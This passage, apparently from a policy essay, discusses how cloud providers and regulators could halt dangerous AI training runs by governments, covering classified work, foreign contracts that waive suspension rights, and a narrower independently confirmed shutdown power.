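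A provider is least likely to act against its own government. If the Pentagon trained a dangerous model on AWS, Amazon would have to confront the government that enforces its export licences and buys its services. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a warning of what could follow. If the work were classified, Amazon also might not be free to report it to a safety regulator. A law could give the regulator cleared inspectors and let a provider's cleared staff speak to them without risking prosecution. But the president could still overrule a regulator who answers to the White House, so Congress or a court would need some power to intervene.

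A provider's contract with a foreign government may sign away its power to suspend service before any danger appears. A safety law could forbid American providers to agree to such terms and declare the terms unenforceable. An American court would follow that law, but an Israeli court might still order Google to pay the contract's penalty for suspending service, and could seize Google's data centres in Israel. The foreign government could also take over the machines, although they would become harder to run without the provider's software updates and spare parts.

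Governments sought such terms because they did not trust American companies, or the US government, to cut them off only for good reasons. If the terms were banned and every American contract allowed a safety shutdown, some governments would buy from a Chinese company or build their own infrastructure, where no outside provider could see even the number of chips in use. They might accept a narrower power, limited to specified dangers such as a very large unreported training run, that required an independent body to confirm the facts. The provider could also stop the computation without blocking access to stored data. That would have left Unit 8200 with its archive, but it would halt a dangerous training run and preserve the records that investigators need.
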